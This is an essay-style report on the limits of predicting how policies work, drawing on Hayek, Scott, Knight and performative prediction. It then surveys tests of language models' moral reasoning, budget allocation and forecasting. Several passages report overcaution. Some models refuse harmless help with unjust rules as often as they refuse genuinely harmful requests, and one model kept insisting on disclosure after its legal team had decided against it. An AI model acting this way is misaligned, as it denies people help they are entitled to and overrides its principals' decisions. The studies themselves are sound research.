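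Lucas thought that if a government announces a rule and people understand it, an economist has some hope of working out their response from how they make decisions. He also thought that no model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must tell citizens what they plan to do. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a method in this spirit, which simulates a policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations adjust. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's own strategy is subject to his criticism. People who try to anticipate policy will presumably also try to anticipate when the government will change its rules. Openness also works poorly against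 fraud, because fraudsters can avoid the triggers an office publishes.

### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central planners can't gather all the knowledge they need to run an economy. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge. But running an economy also takes knowledge of particular times and places, such as that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Many people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. They can't send it to the centre as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave decisions that depend on this knowledge to the "man on the spot".

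Hayek added that a person with local knowledge also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and that prices supply this information. When tin becomes scarce, its users can respond to the higher price by using less, without knowing the cause. Governments have no such signal for most of what they do. A caseworker may know exactly how badly a family in her town needs help, but she has no price with which to compare that need with need elsewhere. Hayek's solution therefore works less well for public administration than for trade, even if he was right about the problem.

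His point about statistics applies less to a language model than it did to a planning board in 1945. A model can read 100,000 letters from claimants without first reducing them to categories, and it can ask each claimant questions. But it can use only what somebody writes down or tells it. If a local landlord evicts tenants who complain, the caseworkers may all know, but the tenants have good reason to leave it out of their letters.

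In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how state officials imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and property registers so that a stranger from the capital could identify people and land. Such categories leave out whatever the officials don't need. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony counted the timber in their forests and ignored the fodder, fruit and medicines that people gathered there. They then replaced the old forests with rows of trees of one species and one age, which were easier to count and manage. Yields were good for nearly a century, but the new forests used up the soil that the old ones had built and were more vulnerable to disease and storms.

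Official categories can also change what they measure. France taxed houses by the number of windows and doors, a quick way to estimate size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott reports that the harm to their health lasted for more than a century.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's work at the end of the long campaign that Austrian economists, Hayek's school, waged against central planning. Levy (2010) sees an important difference, because Scott's planners fail to know society but also reshape it, often successfully, until they know much of what they need to administer it. For example, an office that accepts only monthly wage figures may drive away people with irregular work, and the claims that remain will be easier to predict. A system's forecasts can therefore become more accurate while it serves people worse.

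### Odds that nobody can calculate

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability and argued that one of them can't be measured. Anyone can calculate the odds for a fair die by reasoning about its faces. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire by counting fires in similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is so unusual that there are too few similar cases to count, so he has to rely on his own estimate. Knight called the two measurable kinds risk and the third uncertainty.

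Most large reforms involve uncertainty in this sense. A government that replaces its whole benefits system can compare the change with a handful of earlier reforms at best, all in countries with different courts, labour markets and habits. If a model gives the reform a 70% chance of reducing poverty, that figure may be closer to the manufacturer's estimate, even though it looks like an insurer's.

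Knight acknowledged that the distinction is a matter of degree, since nothing is completely unique. He also described grouping cases by the person who judges them. If an official has made 200 predictions with 70% confidence and 140 came true, that is a reason to trust her next 70% prediction, even if the events had little in common. Forecasting contests score people this way, and can score a model too. Predictions about reforms are harder to score, because the effects take years to appear. Knight observed that we trust a person's judgement within a more or less definite field, so a good record of predicting elections or prices may not carry over to predicting the effects of a pension law.

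### The mathematics of predictions that change behaviour

Computer scientists have since formalized the problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is risky charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Developers normally look for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on a fixed set of cases. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for its loss on a case *z*, and D(*θ*) for the range of cases that arise once an institution uses the model. What matters is then the performative risk:

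PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* from D(*θ*)

The settings appear twice because changing them changes both the predictions and the cases. Institutions usually don't know how D(*θ*) depends on *θ*. They tend to deploy a model, collect new data, retrain it and repeat.

A model is *stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is the loss each model would have on the data that its own use would produce.

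A benefits office's choice of fraud test can change how criminals commit fraud. Suppose the office can choose between two tests that flag the same number of honest claimants. The phone test flags claims that share a phone number, and the wage test flags claims whose stated wages don't match employers' records. When the office uses the phone test, criminal groups switch to stolen identities with separate phones and genuine wage records, which helps them evade both tests. When it uses the wage test, they take more care to match the wages on record but keep sharing phones.

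| Test in use | Fraud that the phone test would catch | Fraud that the wage test would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Phone test | 55% | 50% |
| Wage test | 90% | 65% |

The wage test is optimal because it catches 65% of fraud when the office uses it, while the phone test catches only 55% when used. But in the data collected under the wage test, the phone test appears to catch 90%. If the office retrains on those data, it switches to the phone test and its catch rate drops to 55%. It then keeps the phone test, because the wage test appears to catch only 50% in the new data. The phone test is therefore stable but not optimal. If that 50% were 60%, neither test would be stable, and the office would switch back and forth forever.

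*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Optimality is also harder to establish because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, stability concerns the data that a model's use has produced, while optimality concerns data that other choices would have produced. To learn what those data would have been, an office has to experiment on claimants or have a good theory of how they will respond.

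Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model's settings, so it is large when people respond strongly. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* is the limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the case change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that number is 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance, but if it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

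They also showed that stable and optimal models have similar parameters when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can perform much worse than the optimal one, and identify conditions under which developers can minimise performative risk directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the framework to neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

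Perdomo and colleagues illustrated their result with credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated loan applicants could alter three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines, to look safer. With repeated retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. Because the applicants followed a formula, a government can't use the simulation to learn how strongly real people would respond.

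The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. Institutions are less regular, because criminals share what they have learned and a court may forbid a practice it tolerated last year. A government that relied on the theorem would have to know that no such change was coming, which is a large part of what it wanted to predict.

### Prediction and foresight

In *From Prediction to Foresight* (2024), María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that policymaking needs more than accurate prediction. She describes prediction as estimating how a system will develop, using an understanding of its parts and their interactions, and foresight as exploring several possible futures, evaluating their implications and discussing which would be most desirable. She wants the people affected to take part in that discussion. She warns that a forecast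 can come true because officials or markets act on it. She concludes that AI should support policymakers, not replace them.

One of her reasons, that AI lacks common sense and reasoning, is much less plausible now than in 2024, but her distinction doesn't depend on it. If foresight includes asking which future we want, it requires value judgement, so anyone who thinks that machines can't make value judgements must also deny that they have foresight. This follows from the definition alone and doesn't show that a machine can't anticipate what a court or a fraudster will do. It is therefore clearer to treat anticipating consequences and ranking them as separate abilities.

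Value judgements and predictions affect each other, because nobody can trace every consequence of a rule and an analyst must decide which ones to look for. When France taxed windows, an official who cared only about revenue would have noticed that houses had fewer of them and raised the tax on each one. Only an official who also cared about the people inside would have asked about their health. A model trained to forecast revenue could also miss the effects on health, however accurate its forecasts were.

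### Which limits are specific to machines

Hayek was writing about planning authorities, Lucas about economists, and Scott about foresters and tax officials. If their arguments are sound, they apply to a human ministry as much as to a model that advises it, so they give no reason to prefer a minister's guess to a model's. They are reasons to leave more decisions to people with local knowledge and to make rules that a government can easily reverse. Replacing 1,000 local caseworkers with one system would make Hayek's problem worse, but giving central planners a model that can read every claimant's letter might ease it.

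A model and a minister learn differently. The model's training text describes how people behaved under earlier rules, which is the kind of evidence Lucas distrusted. But the text also includes Lucas's argument and many accounts of people getting round rules. A model that can reason from these is no more limited to extrapolating old trends than an economist who has read them. Prediction is harder where little has been written. For example, nobody has decades of records on how claimants behave when they know an AI agent is deciding their case.

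The use of one model in many offices is a better reason for concern. Suppose each of 100 offices has a 5% chance of choosing a procedure that a criminal group can defeat. If the offices choose independently, about five will be vulnerable, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 15 will be. If they all use the same model and so choose the same procedure, there is a 95% chance that none is vulnerable and a 5% chance that all are. The expected number of vulnerable offices is five in both cases, but if all of them are vulnerable, there is no unaffected office whose results could reveal the problem by comparison. Criminals also gain more from a weakness that works everywhere, so they may try harder to find one.

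Scott's single-species forests were fragile for a similar reason, though forests are only an analogy. Human offices share laws, manuals and training, so their mistakes aren't independent either. And the developer of a shared model can correct an error in every office at once, if somebody notices it.

Finally, a model has nothing to lose if a policy fails. Knight wrote that modern society is organised on the theory that people predict the future better when they bear the results themselves, but he added that the facts were open to some doubt. Officials often don't bear the results either. A minister who designs a pension reform may leave office long before anyone retires under it. Having a stake can also make foresight worse, as it may for the UAE's ministers, whom the government judges partly on how fast they adopt AI. Developers can train a model to forecast accurately without giving it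 a stake in the policy, but they can't make it appear at a public inquiry and face the people it has harmed. That matters to citizens who want someone to answer for a decision, however good the forecast.

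## Controlled tests of moral reasoning in language models

If moral judgement is partly a skill, researchers can look for it by giving models cases and studying the answers, but it is hard to tell what a good answer proves. Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing tests measure moral performance and can't establish moral competence. A model may pick the right patient for a donated kidney only because the case resembles a textbook example.

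UAB Reporter (2026), published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, describes three obstacles to a better test. First, models can imitate expert answers because they have read the standard moral problems and what experts wrote about them. Researchers therefore need new cases, including some that catch a model guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Second, many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test changes both relevant and irrelevant details and checks that only the relevant ones change the answer. Models have failed simpler checks, giving opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short reply. Third, moral standards differ between cultures and fields, so there is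 often no single answer key. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

Most published tests fall well short of what Haas and colleagues want. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. In 52 (75%), researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as online workers' answers, although reasonable people disagree about most complex cases. Only ten studies assessed whether a reasonable person could hold the model's verdict. In 33, researchers asked the model to justify its verdict, but none of the 69 studies checked whether the justification was related to how the model reached that verdict.

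Nearly all the studies also used prepackaged cases, each a few sentences long, in which the experimenter had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. A real benefits file might be 80 pages long, with the decisive fact in a hospital letter near the end or missing. Only three studies tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, as a good caseworker would.

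### Scoring answers against philosophers' checklists

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to score models' moral reasoning instead of their verdicts. They recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI agent has to act. Each of the 23,018 criteria describes one thing that a good analysis would include or avoid, with a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every checklist. The team then used an open model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge which criteria each answer met. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score of at least 76 out of 100. Both missed and false matches lower this score.

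Chiu and colleagues used half of the dilemmas to test 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They mainly scored the models' thinking traces, the notes a model writes before it answers. The models satisfied about four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against one another (41.5% in the paper's text, 47.9% in its table). Scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics or programming. In several model families the smaller versions scored higher than the largest one, probably because they wrote longer notes and so had more chances to meet a criterion.

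A further 150 cases included an instruction to apply a particular moral theory. Models did better with some theories than others, averaging about 65% with utilitarianism and with Kant's ethics of duty, but 58% with virtue ethics and 57% with David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people.

*MoReBench* also scored human answers to test its checklists. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The analyses meant to be of high quality averaged 0.53 out of 1 when they argued for one conclusion and 0.55 when they argued for the other. The sample is small, and this kind of scoring puts short answers at a disadvantage. But philosophers who were trying to write a good answer still fell far short of full marks, so a model's missing points don't show that it reasons worse than they do.

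Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers had written checklists of everything a good answer might mention, while the models had written individual answers, and no single answer mentions everything on such a list. They therefore asked models to write checklists too, using the philosophers' instructions, and had GPT-oss-120b judge how much of each human checklist the model's version captured. They used 100 dilemmas, three frontier models and four small ones.

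| Model | Human points captured by its checklist | Score of its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers do, and that even small models have this knowledge. The frontier models' results make it hard to argue that models overlook the moral side of a written dilemma. But the small models' results also cast doubt on the test, because it can't measure how good the strongest models are if weak ones nearly match them. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the human points than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

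The checklist task may be too easy. It rewards breadth, and some points, such as considering everyone affected or admitting uncertainty, will match a human criterion in almost any dilemma. Researchers could measure this effect by scoring a checklist written for one dilemma against the philosophers' checklist for another. If the score stayed high, generic advice would explain much of the original result.

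The open answers separate the two groups much better, by about ten points or more. To write one, a model has to select points and organise them into an argument, which is closer to what an official does. For example, a caseworker who lists 25 considerations for and against stopping a pension still has to say which one decides the case.

Zhu and Lazar's other main finding is that many criteria in the human checklists may have been flawed. The philosophers had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever side they took. GPT-5.4 judged 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria (44%) too specific and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the original answers of 13 models with the revised criteria, the average rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

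The complaint about some criteria is fair, because they bundled several demands together or required the answer to make a point in a particular way. But more general criteria are easier to meet, so scores would probably have risen even if the originals had been sound. The rewriting also made the test worse at telling models apart. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 against GPT-5.4's 89.9. The 18.4-point difference therefore shows how much a score depends on the strictness of the wording, but not which wording is right. It is also awkward that GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and the first judge of which criteria were unfair.

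The comparison also counted points that only one side made. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists of 11 models contained 2.26 times as many of these unique points as the philosophers' checklists. A large share of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had more unique points about institutional, social or public effects (198 to 135) and about careers, money and reputation (152 to 85). A model assigned these labels, and naming an effect is easier than predicting it correctly. Still, people who doubt models' institutional foresight would expect a difference in this direction.

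Readers judge models' advice more favourably than the *MoReBench* scores would suggest. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, and May told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. May objects that someone can perform well without understanding. Lazar warns in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that an answer's length and style often sway the people who judge it. In a benefits office, a persuasive refusal letter would therefore be a risk as well as a merit, because a claimant who finds its reasons convincing is less likely to appeal.

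### Details that should not change the answer

Several teams have tested how well models reason about moral cases when the experimenter doesn't pick out the relevant facts for them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with lay people and philosophers. On standard cases, GPT-4o scored higher than non-experts on four of five measures, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary by MINT Lab, a research group that includes several of the study's authors. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at identifying what mattered than it had been on the standard cases. This was an early warning that prepackaged cases may overstate models' moral competence, but the models tested are long out of date, and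 Lazar, one of the study's authors, writes that its twelve cases were too few.

Newer studies seem to contradict each other. Shaw and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated emotional stories before moral questions. According to Zhu and Lazar, the study found that these stories could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. In July, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used the same 30 stories and concluded that models mostly disregard them.

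The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases that GPT-5.4 had generated. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case twice, once from a clean version and once with one of Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added as noise. A separate program converted each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers and scored how closely the vectors from the two lists matched, with 1 meaning they pointed in the same direction. Average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for pairs of unrelated cases. A tiny model with half a billion parameters fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the method can detect when a model loses track of the case.

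The method averages the closest-match scores for each feature, so it may still miss the failure that matters most to a claimant. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case but only nine of them when the case is noisy. If the nine match perfectly and the closest match for the tenth scores 0.6, the average is 0.96, higher than any model's average in the study, even though the missing feature might decide the case. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that noise often changed the number of features that models listed, and that a model could score well by giving generic answers.

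The two results may not conflict, because Shaw and colleagues measured judgements and Kilov and colleagues measured lists of features. A sad story could change how much weight the model gives to one item without changing the list. Shaw's result matters more to people who receive official decisions, because it concerns the decision itself. We can't tell from either result how much the same stories would sway people. Kilov and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison, partly because AI-written answers now contaminate online surveys.

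Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that cognitive biases in moral decisions, including a bias towards inaction, were stronger in models than in humans, though the models they tested were older than any in the 2026 studies. In government, which option counts as inaction often depends on procedure. A bias towards inaction helps a pensioner whose payments continue until somebody stops them, but hurts a new applicant whose claim lapses unless somebody approves it, even if both need the money equally.

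The most worrying results about wording come from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), in which nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, made simulated workplace decisions. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and must choose between intervening and waiting for legal review. In another, an agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about data policy or just send a link.

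The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario with the same facts and figures, and crossed them with five levels of stakes. In the chemical scenario, for example, the harm ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 versions of a scenario 100 times per model. They also added runs in which everyone involved wanted the same option and the authorities allowed it, for a total of 10,500 runs per model.

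The largest gap was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where changing the paraphrase moved the rate at which the model took an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. If a benefits system behaved like this, two claimants with identical circumstances could get opposite decisions because one wrote "my hours were cut" and the other wrote "I am working less".

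Libert and colleagues combine four properties into one score:

C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

*S*, stability, is high if paraphrases make little difference. *M* is high if the model's behaviour moves in one direction as the stakes rise, or stays the same. *D* is high if the model makes the same choice nearly every time. For example, an agent that discloses a policy in 50% of runs gets 0, and one that does so in 95% gets 0.81. *P* is high if the model takes the option that everyone wants and the authorities allow, and counts as 0 if it does so no more often than chance. The formula multiplies the four, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Averages over the three scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. A high score in one scenario was weak evidence of a high score in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial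 company.

The models didn't behave randomly, though. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, *M* was at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan to the elderly customer in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it would take half her pension. A sensible official would also consider the cost. The problem is that the models responded to the wording too.

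The 99-point gap may not be typical, because it is the largest in the study and the dilemmas were chosen so that both options were defensible, which is when small influences are most likely to change a decision. The study also had no human comparison group, and people too answer differently when a question is reworded. Several smaller models achieved a combined score near the maximum on the chemical leak by consistently doing what the plant's engineer asked, however much was at stake. That makes them predictable, but a simple fixed rule would be just as predictable. Firmness carried the opposite danger in the financial scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on disclosing details after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

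### Whether judgements fit together

An official who weighs one wrong against another should be able to rank them. If she thinks breaking a promise is worse than unfairness, and unfairness is worse than disrespect, she should also think breaking a promise is worse than disrespect. If her judgements lack this property, called transitivity, no set of numbers for how bad each wrong is could match her choices.

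In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity between January and April. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The test used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model chose which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of asking the same question repeatedly.

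They applied three standards. The first required a single ranking to agree with the model's more probable answer to every pair, and 60% of the sets met it. The second also required the model to give each of those answers at least 90% probability, and only 13% met it. The third allowed a model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice, as a person torn between moral outlooks might, and only 22% met it. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six of those.

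Sixty per cent is far above chance. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so random answers would produce one about 0.24 per cent of the time. Reversing a single close comparison can be enough to make a set of answers inconsistent. But a model can also produce a ranking without comparing the principles. If the pairs always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first description will seem to rank them perfectly, and its ranking will reverse when the descriptions swap places.

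Order did matter. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). At one level of severity, Grok put physical harm first in one order and second to last in the other. Wasson and colleagues note that people show order effects too, and nobody has settled whether the effects are larger in models.

When each model's answers were averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and very similar moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of those four, including GPT-5.2, the average ranking didn't match the model's ranking in any individual set. A small example shows how this can happen. Its figures are the probabilities that a model calls the first wrong worse than the second.

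| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first set of answers, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second set, it reverses all three judgements. Averaging the two sets gives a consistent ranking of A, B and C that the model never used. A government that buys a system because of its average answers could likewise mistake the average for the way the system decides individual cases, which is what affects each citizen.

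A large limitation of the experiment is that the researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities. A ministry would probably leave reasoning on, and it is unknown whether reasoning makes choices more transitive. The experiment also had no human comparison. An earlier study by Regenwetter and colleagues found that human moral judgements were transitive, but it had to estimate people's probabilities from repeated choices.

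Lazar describes a different test of whether judgements fit together. His team built 100 ladders of seven statements, each rung better than the last in one respect, such as the number of people someone helps. Models compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, better rungs should win more often. GLM 4.5 Base, which has had little training beyond text prediction, was coherent in only 10% of cases, while the best models reached 70% to 80%. Training after the text-prediction stage therefore seems to make a model's preferences much more coherent, though not fully. Lazar suspects, but has not yet tested, that they are least coherent on subjects far from that training.

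Older work points the same way. MINT Lab reports a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now obsolete, were much less consistent than people, who were not very consistent themselves. The values that the models endorsed in a questionnaire explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Lazar thinks that reasoning about a single written case is now "either solved or solvable" and that coherence is the main open problem. He may be too generous about single cases, given the weakness of the checklist measure, but he is right that coherence is the next problem. He also notes that courts, colleagues and other institutions help keep people's judgements consistent. An office that decides 100,000 claims a year needs a defensible answer to each, but it also needs to treat similar claimants similarly,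 which tests that score one case at a time can't measure.

### Tests close to government work

One of Lazar's studies deals with rules that don't deserve obedience. He and two colleagues, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, collected realistic requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or that should have had an exception. Helping would have harmed nobody. They added control cases in which a model would be right to refuse. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok rarely refused in either, and Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. Lazar blames the way developers train models to follow rules, not a lack of ability. Whatever the cause, a system that refused as often as the GPT models did would probably just give the list of accepted excuses to the claimant who missed her appointment to sit with a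 dying neighbour.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports the test closest to an actual governance decision. The researchers asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany between 12 areas. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, none of which is still a leading model. Each prompt gave the total budget ($390 billion for Spain, $1.2 trillion for Germany) and described the country's main problems. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each model, which produced 48 budgets, and compared these with approximate figures for actual European spending.

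| Area | Usual share of social spending | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% |
| Health | 25–30% | about 19% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | about 6% |
| Employment | 5–6% | about 11% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models' budgets reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than actual public spending. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Their list of usual spending shares omits education, justice and the environment, which the models also had to fund, so the models had less left for pensions. The Spanish prompt also mentioned a housing crisis and high youth unemployment, so giving more money to housing and jobs was a reasonable response. Current spending is not a moral standard either, and a Spaniard under 30 might think the models'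 budget fairer than the government's.

The pension figure is still a serious failure, because most of that money is already owed. The models' average would give Spanish pensioners about $60 billion, while the usual share would be $156 billion to $176 billion. No government could make such a cut without breaking promises to people who have already retired and can't go back to work. The mistake seems to come less from bad values than from treating the budget as if none of it were already committed. The prompt didn't mention the state's existing commitments, which made this mistake more likely, but an experienced budget official would have asked about them.

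The models also disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions an average of 25.6% of the Spanish budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. A government that let a model draft its budget would therefore make a large value judgement by choosing a supplier. The supplier's nationality would be a poor guide to the model's priorities, since the two models with the most similar budgets were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. The published significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences. Some of the statistics are higher than 24 budgets per country could produce, apparently because the analysis counted each spending line as a separate observation.

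Some models also gave different answers to the same prompt. Across six answers, DeepSeek-V3 gave Spanish health care between 7% and 24% of the budget, or roughly $27 billion to $94 billion. Claude Sonnet 4 gave Spanish pensions between 24% and 26%, but its figure for German pensions ranged from 15% to 26%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 proposed almost the same division for both countries, although the prompts described quite different problems.

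The experiment had no human participants. Budget officials and ordinary citizens might also shortchange pensioners after reading the same two paragraphs about Spain, in which case the problem would be mainly with the question. Researchers could test this by giving them the same prompt, and by giving current models a list of what each state already owes.

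## Tests of forecasting and of predicting what policies do

Tests of foresight have an advantage over tests of moral reasoning because events eventually show whose forecast was better. But the forecasts that are easiest to score, such as how many cars a company will deliver, are often the least useful to a government. To test institutional foresight, researchers have to know both what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it.

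### Forecasting events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between AI systems and professional forecasters since 2024. The AI systems, or bots, typically search the news, pass what they find to one or more language models and combine the answers. In the spring 2026 contest, a typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions.

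If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave to that outcome. Suppose the professionals say 80% and the bots say 70%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80) = −13.4 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.30/0.20) = +40.5 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, the bots average 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5, or about −2.6 points per question. A forecaster therefore gains nothing in the long run by stating a probability she doesn't believe.

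The same arithmetic gives a sense of how large a gap between the teams is:

| Bots' forecast when 80% is right | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| 77% | −0.26 |
| 73% | −1.3 |
| 50% | −19.3 |

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03 per question, roughly as if they had answered 50% whenever the professionals correctly answered 80%. By spring 2026 their score was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer contest. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93% of the time. The comparison with the table is rough because some of the real questions have numerical answers.

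This near-tie is between teams. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a government that bought an average system would probably get much worse forecasts than the ten best bots produced as a team.

AI systems have also started to win open contests. On 5 September they took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that no AI had won it before. A few weeks earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had warned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Its author, Robert de Neufville, gave this warning against his own interest, since he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. He also estimates that a model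 can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. That speed helps in a contest with many questions and would also help in a ministry.

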